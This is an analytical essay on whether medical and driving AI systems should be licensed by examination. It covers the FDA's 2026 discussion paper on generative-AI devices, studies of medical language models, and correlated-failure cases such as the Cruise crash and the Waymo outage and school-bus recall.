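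A bill in Congress, House bill 238, covers only prescribing. Sponsored by the Arizona Republican David Schweikert, it would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state authorises the AI and the FDA approves it. According to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), the House referred the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce in January 2025. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

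The bill would require an AI prescriber to get both a state's permission and federal product approval, through two systems that the law has mostly kept apart. Even without the bill, Utah has let AI renew prescriptions and, in a one-year pilot, prescribe for acne.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and changes no policy. The agency left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The paper does not propose a licence, but it borrows from licensing. In its announcement, the FDA described a "competency assessment" inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated.

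The agency would first place each function of a product on two axes. One measures how independently the function acts, in four steps: information that directs nobody, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The other measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics lists some of the agency's examples:

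| What the function does | Lower consequences | Higher consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts autonomously | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Advice about chest pain ranks high even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the ranking if the rest of the message tells the patient what to do. The FDA is also considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than the same functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a bad answer. Sending too many or too few people to hospital would count as a harm.

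The FDA would want more evidence for riskier functions. But the agency has not said how much evidence each part of the grid requires or how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Benchmarking, the first stage of evaluation, is a set of standard tests that involve no patients. DHInsights names five areas of competence, and Innolitics gives the more detailed elements within them. Put together, they look like this:

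| Area | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients who need special care |
| Analytic capabilities | Asking the right follow-up questions, not settling on a diagnosis too soon, calculating doses |
| Safety behaviour | Recognising emergencies, staying within the approved task, admitting uncertainty |
| Communication | Clear language, empathy, no coercion |
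| Generalisability | Consistent answers when a question is repeated or reworded, and across accents, dialects and groups of patients |

Systems that carry out several steps on their own, such as ordering a test and acting on the result, would face additional assessments, for example of whether they detect when a tool has failed and wait for a human before doing anything irreversible.

The FDA's version includes some tests that are not part of the examinations doctors take, such as rewording a question to see whether the diagnosis changes.

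The agency would test the finished product rather than the underlying model alone. WSGR, another law firm, explains that performance also depends on the company's instructions to the model, the documents the model can search, its safeguards and the user interface. A model that scored well by itself could still give wrong answers in a product that connected it to an outdated drug database.

The second stage is clinical confirmation, which would show whether the product works in realistic conditions. Innolitics lists five methods, from the least to the most demanding:

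1. run the product on stored data from real patients;
2. run it alongside live care, but hide its answers from the people treating the patients;
3. have trained actors play patients;
4. have clinicians judge its answers in real cases;
5. run a prospective study, sometimes with patients assigned at random.

The third method closely resembles the clinical stations where medical students examine actors. The FDA suggests that some products might not need a prospective study.

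### A median clinician or a panel

Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so the FDA needs something to compare the product with. It suggests either the median practicing clinician or a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care.

The majority verdict of a panel of clinicians can be much more accurate than the median clinician. Suppose that each of five clinicians is right in 80 per cent of cases, that their mistakes are independent, and that every case has a yes-or-no answer. The majority is then right in about 94 per cent of cases. Software that is right in 88 per cent would easily beat the median clinician but fall well short of the panel. Real clinicians tend to find the same cases hard, so the gap would be smaller in practice, but a manufacturer would still have good reason to prefer the median as the benchmark.

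The FDA also raises the choice between generalists and specialists, as Microsoft's study did, and asks whether the right unit is sometimes a clinician working with the software. According to WSGR, the agency also asks about comparing the product with what would happen to the patient without it. That might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all, so the same software could pass in a remote district but fail in a city.

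### Less certainty before approval

The FDA also asks whether it should accept greater uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before approval if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and checking for gradual deterioration.

The consultancy Innolitics welcomes the idea and calls it the most important in the paper. It argues that a study before approval tests only one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. It adds that monitoring would catch failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics has an interest in cheaper approvals, but its point about testing only one version is sound.

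Licensing a product after limited testing exposes patients to the remaining uncertainty about its error rate. If it makes no serious mistake in 3,000 test cases, the rule of three puts its true rate of serious mistakes at no more than about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At 100,000 consultations a week, that allows up to about 100 serious mistakes a week until somebody notices. Doubling the number of test cases, again with no serious mistake, would halve that limit before any patient was at risk.

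Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the FDA has suggested this trade before, in guidance on other devices, but in her experience has been reluctant to make it. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, while the ideas for testing before approval appear to fit existing processes. Covington expects that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI in devices in 2019, and its key guidance came several years later.

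### Responses to the FDA

The FDA's comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses including device makers and model developers, submitted one of the more detailed filings, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence to ask for, but not as a new classification system. It worries that with abrupt boundaries, small differences in description would lead to large differences in regulation, and companies would design products to stay on the less regulated side. It also wants worked examples, because two manufacturers might otherwise place similar products differently.

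The Chamber objects most directly to borrowing from medical licensing. It wants regulators to test whether a product performs specified tasks under its intended conditions, and to avoid suggesting that the product has "human-like or generalized competence". The FAA advises engineers against personifying AI for similar reasons. The objection has some force, since a product that passes tests in five areas of competence may look to a patient like a qualified doctor. But testing tasks one at a time brings back the original problem that a general-purpose model has too many tasks to list.

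Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because, they argue, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The AMA called for risk-based oversight.

### Disciplining a model

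Bihorac writes that a doctor's licence binds a person who can be examined, disciplined and asked to explain a choice. Under the Cicero Institute's bill, the licence binds a company while software makes the decisions. The company must name a physician as medical director, but the bill protects that physician from automatic professional liability for what the AI does.

Fines and the loss of a licence give a company reasons to be careful, but they do not punish individuals as medical discipline does, where someone who made a reckless decision may lose their career. The nearest equivalent would be to hold named executives or engineers responsible for releasing a system they knew to be unsafe. Under the AMA's approach, developers are responsible for what they build, health systems for where they use it, and doctors for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. This is sensible, although a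 patient may have to sue all three to establish who was at fault.

Boards, which mostly act on complaints about individuals, would also have to start judging error rates. Suppose a doctor sees 5,000 patients a year and makes one serious mistake. A model that makes such mistakes half as often, and handles 200 consultations a day in each of 1,000 hospitals, would make 20 a day. If a board counted these mistakes the way it counts complaints against a doctor, the model would look far more dangerous, though it is the safer of the two. To judge the rate, the board would also need to know how many consultations went well.

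Suspension is harder still. Colleagues can usually take over a suspended doctor's patients, but suspending this model would remove 200,000 consultations a day, the work of 10,000 doctors seeing 20 patients each. If the hospitals no longer had those doctors, some patients would go without care, and a board might hesitate to suspend it even on good evidence. A state that licenses such a system should therefore require hospitals to keep a fallback, much as they keep generators for power cuts.

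Boards can also take milder measures, such as barring a doctor from prescribing certain drugs without ending the doctor's career. A regulator could likewise bar a model from advising on chest pain while letting it continue to renew prescriptions. This works if the fault is confined to a known task, but it would not help if the model had started to invent test results at random.

### Whether an updated model is the same licensee

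A doctor who attends a course keeps the same record and responsibility for past mistakes, but an updated model may behave quite differently from the version that passed the examination. The retraining experiment that Kim cites shows that even a small technical change can affect how a model behaves.

If every update to a model creates a new licensee, a company that updates its model every two months would go through 12 versions during a two-year provisional licence and never finish the probation. If no update does, the company could earn a licence with one model and treat patients with another. Licensing the company instead does not solve the problem, because the evidence of competence would still come from tests of software that the company may have replaced.

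The FDA is considering intermediate rules that, according to Arnold & Porter, range from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to agency permission before each change. A manufacturer could also agree a plan with the FDA that lists the changes it may make without a new application. After a larger change, the product could be retested on the tests it passed the first time. Retesting is probably the best available answer, since it ties the licence to a level of performance and not to a particular set of model weights. It requires test questions that the developer has not seen, because otherwise each new version could be trained on the answers.

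Many manufacturers rent the model inside their product from a larger developer, which may update it without telling them. Innolitics advises them to negotiate for advance notice of updates and the right to keep using a fixed version. It has also suggested running a standard test every night to catch unannounced changes. The FDA has suggested a voluntary, confidential file in which the developer would describe the model and promise to give notice of updates, but the agency acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

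### Who would examine the machine

The Federation of State Medical Boards, the boards' national body, wants doctor-level standards for AI that diagnoses patients or renews prescriptions, according to Landi (2026), in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*. State boards know how to investigate doctors, but not how to tell whether a model has memorised its test or deteriorated over time. The Federation's recommendations would take effect only where individual boards adopted them.

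State medical boards' lack of technical expertise may matter less than it seems, because they already rely on national examinations to test doctors. The FDA asks whether qualified third parties could do something similar for AI by keeping secret test sets, running parts of the assessment and supplying expert judges. A state board could then require a result from a national assessment and concentrate on local practice. Each board would still need engineers to investigate serious failures, and all 50 would be competing to hire them.

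The division of powers between the states, which regulate the practice of medicine, and the FDA, which regulates products, would remain awkward. RAPS reports that members of an FDA advisory panel disagreed over whether accountability for generative AI belonged to the agency, the manufacturers or the health systems that use it, and some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all. A system that diagnoses patients unaided is arguably both a product and a practitioner, so the states and the FDA could each reasonably expect the other to check it.

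### Models that escape review

Supporters of licensing can accept many of these objections and still argue that the alternative is worse. Boards examine doctors on only a sample of the situations they will face, and the FDA reasons that nobody can test open-ended software on everything either. Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, told MedTech Dive that without leadership from the FDA, companies would face either a patchwork of rules, or bad actors followed by a hasty reaction.

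The best argument for licensing is that general-purpose models now avoid medical review altogether. The FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", and a product is a device only if it has a medical purpose. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA's discussion paper applies only to functions that meet this definition. Covington adds that the agency did not explain which functions do. A company that makes no medical claims for its general assistant can therefore let it answer questions about chest pain without showing anyone how good the answers are, while a company that offers the same model as a heart adviser needs the FDA's permission.

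This is a strong argument for reviewing such models, but a licence alone would not close the gap. Licensing works for doctors because the law forbids everyone else from practising medicine. If developers of general assistants could operate without a licence, only companies that wanted the official label would apply. If the law banned unlicensed medical advice from AI, developers would have to get a licence or make their assistants refuse to give it, and someone would have to decide whether an unlicensed assistant could still answer a question such as "my chest hurts, should I worry?"

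## What a human examination shows about a machine

The main objection to licensing machines by examination is that a pass tells us less about a machine than the same pass tells us about a person. The argument has four steps:

1. An examination covers only a small sample of the situations that arise in the job.
2. Examiners can infer general competence from that sample because human candidates share many abilities and motives that nobody tests.
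3. A machine may pass without having those abilities and motives.
4. The same pass is therefore weaker evidence of general competence in a machine than in a person.

Passing a human examination is weaker evidence of competence for a machine than for a person. This does not mean that the machine is less safe, and it could be better at the job than any person.

### What a sample can prove

An examination tests only a small sample of what an operator will have to do. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that authorities grant driving licences on the assumption that knowing the rules and completing a simple test course are enough to show the abilities needed for "arbitrary real world driving tasks".

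A small sample can show a lot if the examiner draws it at random. Suppose a medical examiner randomly draws 300 questions from a bank of 20,000 and a candidate answers all 300 correctly. By the rule of three, the candidate's error rate on the whole bank is at most about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This calculation does not depend on the candidate being human, so it works equally well for software, provided the developer has not trained it on the bank.

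The 1 per cent limit on the error rate applies only to questions like those in the bank. If the bank represents 95 per cent of the cases a doctor meets, the overall limit is 0.95 × 1 + 5, or about 6 per cent, because the error rate on the other 5 per cent could be as high as 100 per cent. Experience might suggest that doctors who know the bank this well get 5 per cent of the other cases wrong, which would lower the limit to 1.2 per cent. For a machine that has the same perfect score but gets half of the other cases wrong, the limit would be about 3.5 per cent.

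The examination can also miss a weakness that the question bank covers. If 1 question in 300 is about a pregnant patient and the software gets all of these wrong, it still has a 37 per cent chance of a perfect score, because the examiner may not draw any of them.

### Abilities that nobody tests

Examiners fill the gaps in a human licence test with what they know about people, for example that pilots want to survive the flight. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends that regulators consider such assumptions as well as what the test covers. The assumptions hold often enough for the examination to be useful, but there are exceptions. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

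In *Informing Autonomous System Design* (2018), Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, relates skill-, rule- and knowledge-based reasoning to expertise and uncertainty. In driving, holding a lane is a skill and stopping at a red light is following a rule. Working out what to do when a stranger waves you away from a flooded road takes knowledge. A driving test samples skills and rules fairly well, but the examiner mostly has to assume that the candidate can handle situations that require knowledge, such as the flooded road.

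Passing an examination is also only one of the requirements for a human licence. According to NCME's *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing, the final decision to let someone practise requires checking all the credentials the job needs, such as a completed education. A doctor has spent years among teachers and colleagues who would probably have noticed any strange behaviour. Software that has only passed the examination lacks this other evidence. Supervised deployment, which Bergman and colleagues propose for medical AI, would supply some of it.

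A less obvious problem is that examinations tend to leave out whatever people find easy. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, point out that test designers select and calibrate questions using the answers of a particular human population. A question that everyone gets right doesn't separate good candidates from bad ones, so there is little reason to keep it. An invented job shows what can happen when a machine takes such a test:

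| Tasks | Share of the job | Person's error rate | Machine's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for people | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Easy for people | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Whole job | 100% | 5% | 9.5% |

The machine would score 95 per cent on an examination of only the hard tasks and the person 50 per cent, but the machine would make almost twice as many mistakes as the person at work.

### Whether a score means the same thing

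A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on benchmarks for language models, breaks construct validity into parts. A driving test has face validity if it looks like a test of driving, though such a test can easily predict very little about how well people will drive. It has content validity if it covers all the important aspects of driving, and predictive validity if people who do well on it go on to drive well.

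A test that is valid for people may not be valid for machines. Sühr and colleagues compare the problem to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse to measure, and a reading of zero would not mean that it was dead.

The property a test needs here is measurement invariance. It means that candidates with the same underlying ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols:

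F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the ability, y is a particular level of it, and g is the group. F is the probability of scoring at or below a given mark. If the equation holds, then once we know a candidate's ability, learning that the candidate is a machine should not change our forecast of the score.

Psychologists often check this with a simple model of each question or test:

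score = α + λ × ability + chance

Estimating α and λ separately for each group shows whether they differ. Suppose a candidate's score is α + λ × ability, where ability is the number of patients out of 100 whom the candidate would treat correctly. For doctors, let α be 0 and λ be 1, so a score of 80 means 80 patients treated correctly. For software that has read thousands of old examination papers, let α be 50 and λ be 0.5. The same score then means 60 patients treated correctly, so the software mistreats twice as many patients as the doctor.

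Sühr and colleagues take their main example from personality tests, in which people rate statements from 1 to 5. To catch people who agree with everything, designers include opposite statements and reverse the scoring for half of them. A model that answers 4 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" scores 4 and 2, an average of 3. In one human sample, the averages for different traits ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's average looks like an ordinary person's even though its answers contradict each other. Earlier research by Sühr found this pattern in real models.

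The argument is mainly against attributing human traits such as intelligence or personality to models. Regulators have less need to attribute such traits. If an examination were a random sample of the actual work, regulators could just count the mistakes. The argument matters most when the examination tests something other than the work itself, such as answering multiple-choice questions instead of treating patients.

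### Altered examination questions

An alien failure is an error that a competent human would not make in the same situation. An examiner can look for such failures by changing an examination question in a way that shouldn't trouble anyone who understands the subject.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice medical questions. They replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions, and the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was definitely right. They then gave six models both versions. Three of them scored as follows:

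| Model | Correct on the originals | Correct on the altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 |

Bedi and colleagues conclude that models are more brittle than their scores suggest and, for now, should only support clinicians who oversee them. Scores fell far less for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are trained to reason at length before answering, than for Llama. This suggests the weakness was already shrinking in early 2025.

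However, no people took the altered test. Human candidates may also find "None of the other answers" awkward, since they are used to picking the best option on the list. Without their scores, we can't tell how much of the drop is peculiar to machines and how much occurs because the questions are harder.

There is some evidence that different things make questions hard for people and for models. Sühr and colleagues cite one study in which people and models responded differently to subtle changes of meaning, and another in which models did better when the correct answer was a common string of text. A medical board could not work out from either finding how often a model and a doctor would miss the same question.

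Leading models score so well on unaltered examinations that there is little left to measure. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026) tested four leading models of 2025 on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. They scored between 95.6 and 97.2 per cent, with no significant difference between any two. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 98.4 per cent of the easy questions right and 93.2 per cent of the difficult ones, roughly the pattern we would expect from a human candidate. The other three did significantly worse on questions with images, which their overall scores don't show.

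The gap between AI performance on examinations and on realistic cases has narrowed too. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) describes models that rivalled humans on question banks but did less well in simulated consultations and on real emergency cases. Since then, AI systems have outperformed physicians on the emergency records in Boston and on Microsoft's simulated cases. In both studies, though, the information came from a professional's record or a cooperative simulation, and was more orderly than what patients provide.

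### Patients who leave things out

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

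The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants then chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as those using one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

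Some of the information disappeared on the way to the model and some on the way back:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only 7 of those participants supplied more later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, but only 34 per cent of these were correct, and participants were poor at picking out the right ones.

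Some of these failures may not be peculiar to machines. A doctor answering the same messages would also have received incomplete stories, and the study had no group of doctors for comparison. But doctors learn to ask for what a patient has left out, and medical schools test them on it with actors. One pair of conversations looks less like a human error. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

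Bean and colleagues also measured how well an examination would have predicted these results. They matched licensing questions to the topic of each scenario, which gave 30 comparisons across the three models. In 26 of them, the models scored higher on the questions than participants using the models scored on the scenarios, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. Simulated participants, played by a language model, did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted the real ones.

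All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out a patient's story. A regulator could test this by repeating the experiment with a new model, but couldn't tell from the model's examination score.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped, then moved off again, dragging her underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

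Cruise commissioned an outside investigation, which Koopman analyses in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). The investigators found that the car had not detected the pedestrian beneath it and was carrying out a safety manoeuvre to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable state such as being parked out of traffic.

Several errors led to a Cruise robotaxi dragging a pedestrian, according to Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). The software did not recognise that another vehicle was about to hit her in the next lane, and it lost track of her after that impact. When the robotaxi moved off, the software no longer took into account that the vehicle had just run over what was presumably a person. Her legs were partly in view of one of the robotaxi's cameras throughout the dragging.

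A competent driver who has just run somebody over knows that the person is still there. No examiner tests for this, because even infants understand that things still exist when they are out of sight. An examiner might even have approved of pulling out of the traffic, which is sensible after most minor collisions.

We can't tell from one crash how often such failures occur, but it suggests a precaution. Cruise's remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost at once. Koopman notes that the company could have prevented the dragging by making the car wait for the staff's confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian.

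### Odd human errors and tests aimed at machines

Defenders of examinations can reply that people fail in odd ways too. Cummings, interviewed by Martin (2018) in *When Will Autonomous Vehicles be Safe Enough?*, says that almost every driver has missed an exit while lost in thought, and that having your eyes on the road doesn't mean you see everything in front of you. A driver may look straight at a motorcycle and pull out anyway, which would baffle an engineer who had never met a human.

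Human drivers make mistakes too, which is a fair point against anyone who expects machines to be flawless. But we have a century of experience of how often people make them, and traffic law, road design and insurance premiums all allow for them. We don't yet have that experience with a new machine, and we haven't made similar allowances for its mistakes.

A more promising reply is that examiners can write tests for the weaknesses machines are known to have. Cummings argues that we certify human drivers by their performance on agreed tests, not by examining their brains "cell by cell," and that we should certify driverless cars the same way. But she would give early driverless cars a much stricter vision test than people take, because their sensors have known limitations, and relax it as the technology improves. She cites research in which a small alteration to a stop sign made software read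 it as a 45 mph speed limit. Examiners could include altered signs like this in a machine's vision test, though they have no reason to include them in a person's.

Some proposed tests work this way, including the FDA's reworded medical questions. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, says in The Hill that others could use its method to run thousands of the rarest and most dangerous driving scenarios.

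But an examiner has to know about a weakness before testing for it. Before the Cruise crash, few people would have thought of putting a dummy under a stationary car to see whether it drives off. Scenarios that are rare and dangerous for people are also not necessarily the ones that confuse software.

London and Danks think the problem is more fundamental than missing tests. With ordinary cruise control, the driver decides whether the road and traffic are suitable, so engineers only need to set a standard for holding a steady speed. An automated car has to recognise for itself what kind of situation it is in. Engineers can't set a pass mark for handling situations that nobody has specified, and London and Danks doubt that such standards are possible.

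Randomly varied traffic can reveal unforeseen failures, as long as the simulation includes the elements that cause them. The simulated traffic in Michigan's Driving Intelligence Test exposed faults in Autoware that nobody had listed in advance.

### Whether strangeness matters

Another reply is that a regulator should care how much harm an error does, not how strange it is. Suppose doctors make 100 serious mistakes in 10,000 consultations, all of them familiar, while software makes 50 in the same number, of which 20 are familiar and 30 are bizarre. Rejecting the software because of the bizarre mistakes would mean 50 more serious mistakes per 10,000 consultations, which would be hard to justify to the patients.

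How strange a mistake is can still affect how much harm it does, because people guard against the mistakes they expect. A pharmacist checks doses for misplaced decimal points, and a cyclist keeps away from parked cars in case a door opens. But people don't expect a stationary car to drive off with someone underneath, so they take no precautions against it.

A machine that makes different mistakes from a person could also be useful. If a radiologist and a program each miss 10 per cent of tumours, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1 per cent. But this helps only if someone can tell which of them to believe when they disagree, and in practice people often fail to benefit. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone. In another, physicians who used language models diagnosed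 only slightly better than unaided physicians, and worse than the models alone.

The argument from harm is sound, then, but it requires knowing the figures of 20 and 30, which an examination cannot provide. Regulators have to measure the work itself, and once they have, the objection is much weaker. After 271 million miles on ordinary streets, it matters little whether Waymo's remaining crashes are the kind a person would have. Where the cars drove those miles matters more. London and Danks warn that a claim such as two million miles without an accident is relatively uninformative without that detail, and Waymo's trouble with construction zones on freeways supports their warning.

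Until there is such a record, the objection applies to approving a machine because it passed, but much less to rejecting one because it failed. Henry Liu, who led the Michigan work, told Fortune that a test would keep poorly performing vehicles off the road, much as it does incompetent human drivers. Autoware hit so many simulated pedestrians that no theory about human traits is needed to conclude that it wasn't ready for city streets.

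The objection is also stronger the further the examination is from the job. Software that screens for diabetic eye disease analyses the same kind of photograph in the clinic as in its trial, so a regulator has little to infer about how it will perform. But if a chatbot has only answered multiple-choice questions, the regulator has to infer almost everything about how well it will advise frightened people at home. Regulators could reduce the guesswork by recording the examination scores of many systems and comparing them with how well the systems later perform. If the two were closely related, a pass would be evidence of competence in machines for the same reason that it is in people. The Oxford study made a small start with 30 comparisons and found almost no relation.

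## Failures shared by every copy of a system

A machine can match the average human's failure rate and still pose a risk that human operators don't. A driving licence covers one person, while an approval covers thousands of copies of the same design. Any fault in the design is in every copy, so one event can make many of them fail in the same way, often at the same time. The mistake may be an ordinary one, but it becomes serious when a whole fleet makes it at once.

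### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose 10,000 human operators each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on any given day. On average, 0.1 of them fail per day, or one every ten days. Now replace them with 10,000 copies of a machine with a single fault that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing each day and stops every copy when it does. The average is again 10,000 × 0.00001, or 0.1 failures a day.

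The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is about 0.1 for the 10,000 human operators and about 1,000 for the shared fault. Each operator contributes about 0.00001. The shared fault has a 0.00001 probability of causing 10,000 failures, so its variance is about 0.00001 × 10,000².

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
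| Variance | About 0.1 | About 1,000 |
| Days with any failure | About 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Failures on such a day | Usually 1 | 10,000 |

Most real faults lie somewhere between these extremes. If n operators each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then

variance = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 10,000 operators, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance about 100 times larger than it would be if they failed independently.

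Accident statistics reveal this kind of risk poorly. Over ten years, the human operators would have about 365 failures, while the machines would have a 96 per cent chance of having none. Adding cars to the fleet doesn't help, because the strength of the evidence depends on the number of days on which the shared fault could have appeared. By the rule of three, showing that its daily probability is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 days without a failure, or more than 800 years.

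If 10,000 simultaneous failures did 10,000 times as much harm as one, the two cases would be equally bad on average. The objection therefore depends on harm growing faster than the number of failures, and there are good reasons to think it often does.

Emergency services have a fixed capacity. A city that can tow 50 cars an hour can deal with one stalled car, but would need 200 hours to remove 10,000, and the stalled cars would get in the tow trucks' way.

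Insurers rely on failures being spread out. If each failure costs $50,000, both groups cost an average of $1.8 million a year. With human operators, even an unusually bad year of 55 failures costs less than $3 million. The shared fault occurs once every 274 years on average, but it costs $500 million in a day, so an insurer needs far more capital, or a reinsurer, to cover it.

The public may also tolerate scattered deaths more readily than the same number at once. More than 100 people die on American roads on an average day, mostly in separate crashes. A software fault that killed 100 people in an afternoon would probably take the whole fleet off the road, even if the fleet had prevented more deaths than that during the year. Passengers would then go back to human drivers and lose the safety benefit.

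### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in these requests created a backlog.

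Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten employees each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If requests rise from 5 a minute to 30, 200 cars will be waiting after 20 minutes, and the next request will wait 10 minutes.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, though some had ordinary causes such as congestion. In more than 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars, since Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*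 (2025).

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. Between 2 p.m. and midnight, the city received 42 separate reports of incidents involving automated cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters had to move another that was in the way at the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers, who were already handling about 40 per cent more calls than usual, spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, most of it on hold.

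The agency acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut. But the hotline figures show why harm can grow faster than the number of failures. The event that stopped the cars also increased demand for ambulances and kept callers from reaching the people who could move the cars.

A driving test would probably not have found this weakness, because a single car at a dark junction would have requested confirmation, received it within seconds and driven on. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer of them.

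### School buses and closed freeways

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too soon.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, so the software sometimes treated a Waymo waiting behind a school bus as an obstruction. The car then moved off to get out of the way.

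The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all with the same defect. Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but no collisions. It updated every car between 5 and 17 November. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the Austin school district alone had documented 19 illegal passes.

Some cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the update. The NTSB is investigating a case in Austin on 12 January 2026 in which six vehicles, at least one of them a Waymo, passed a stopped school bus. On 9 November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymos to determine whether the update had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. Waymo says it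 has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

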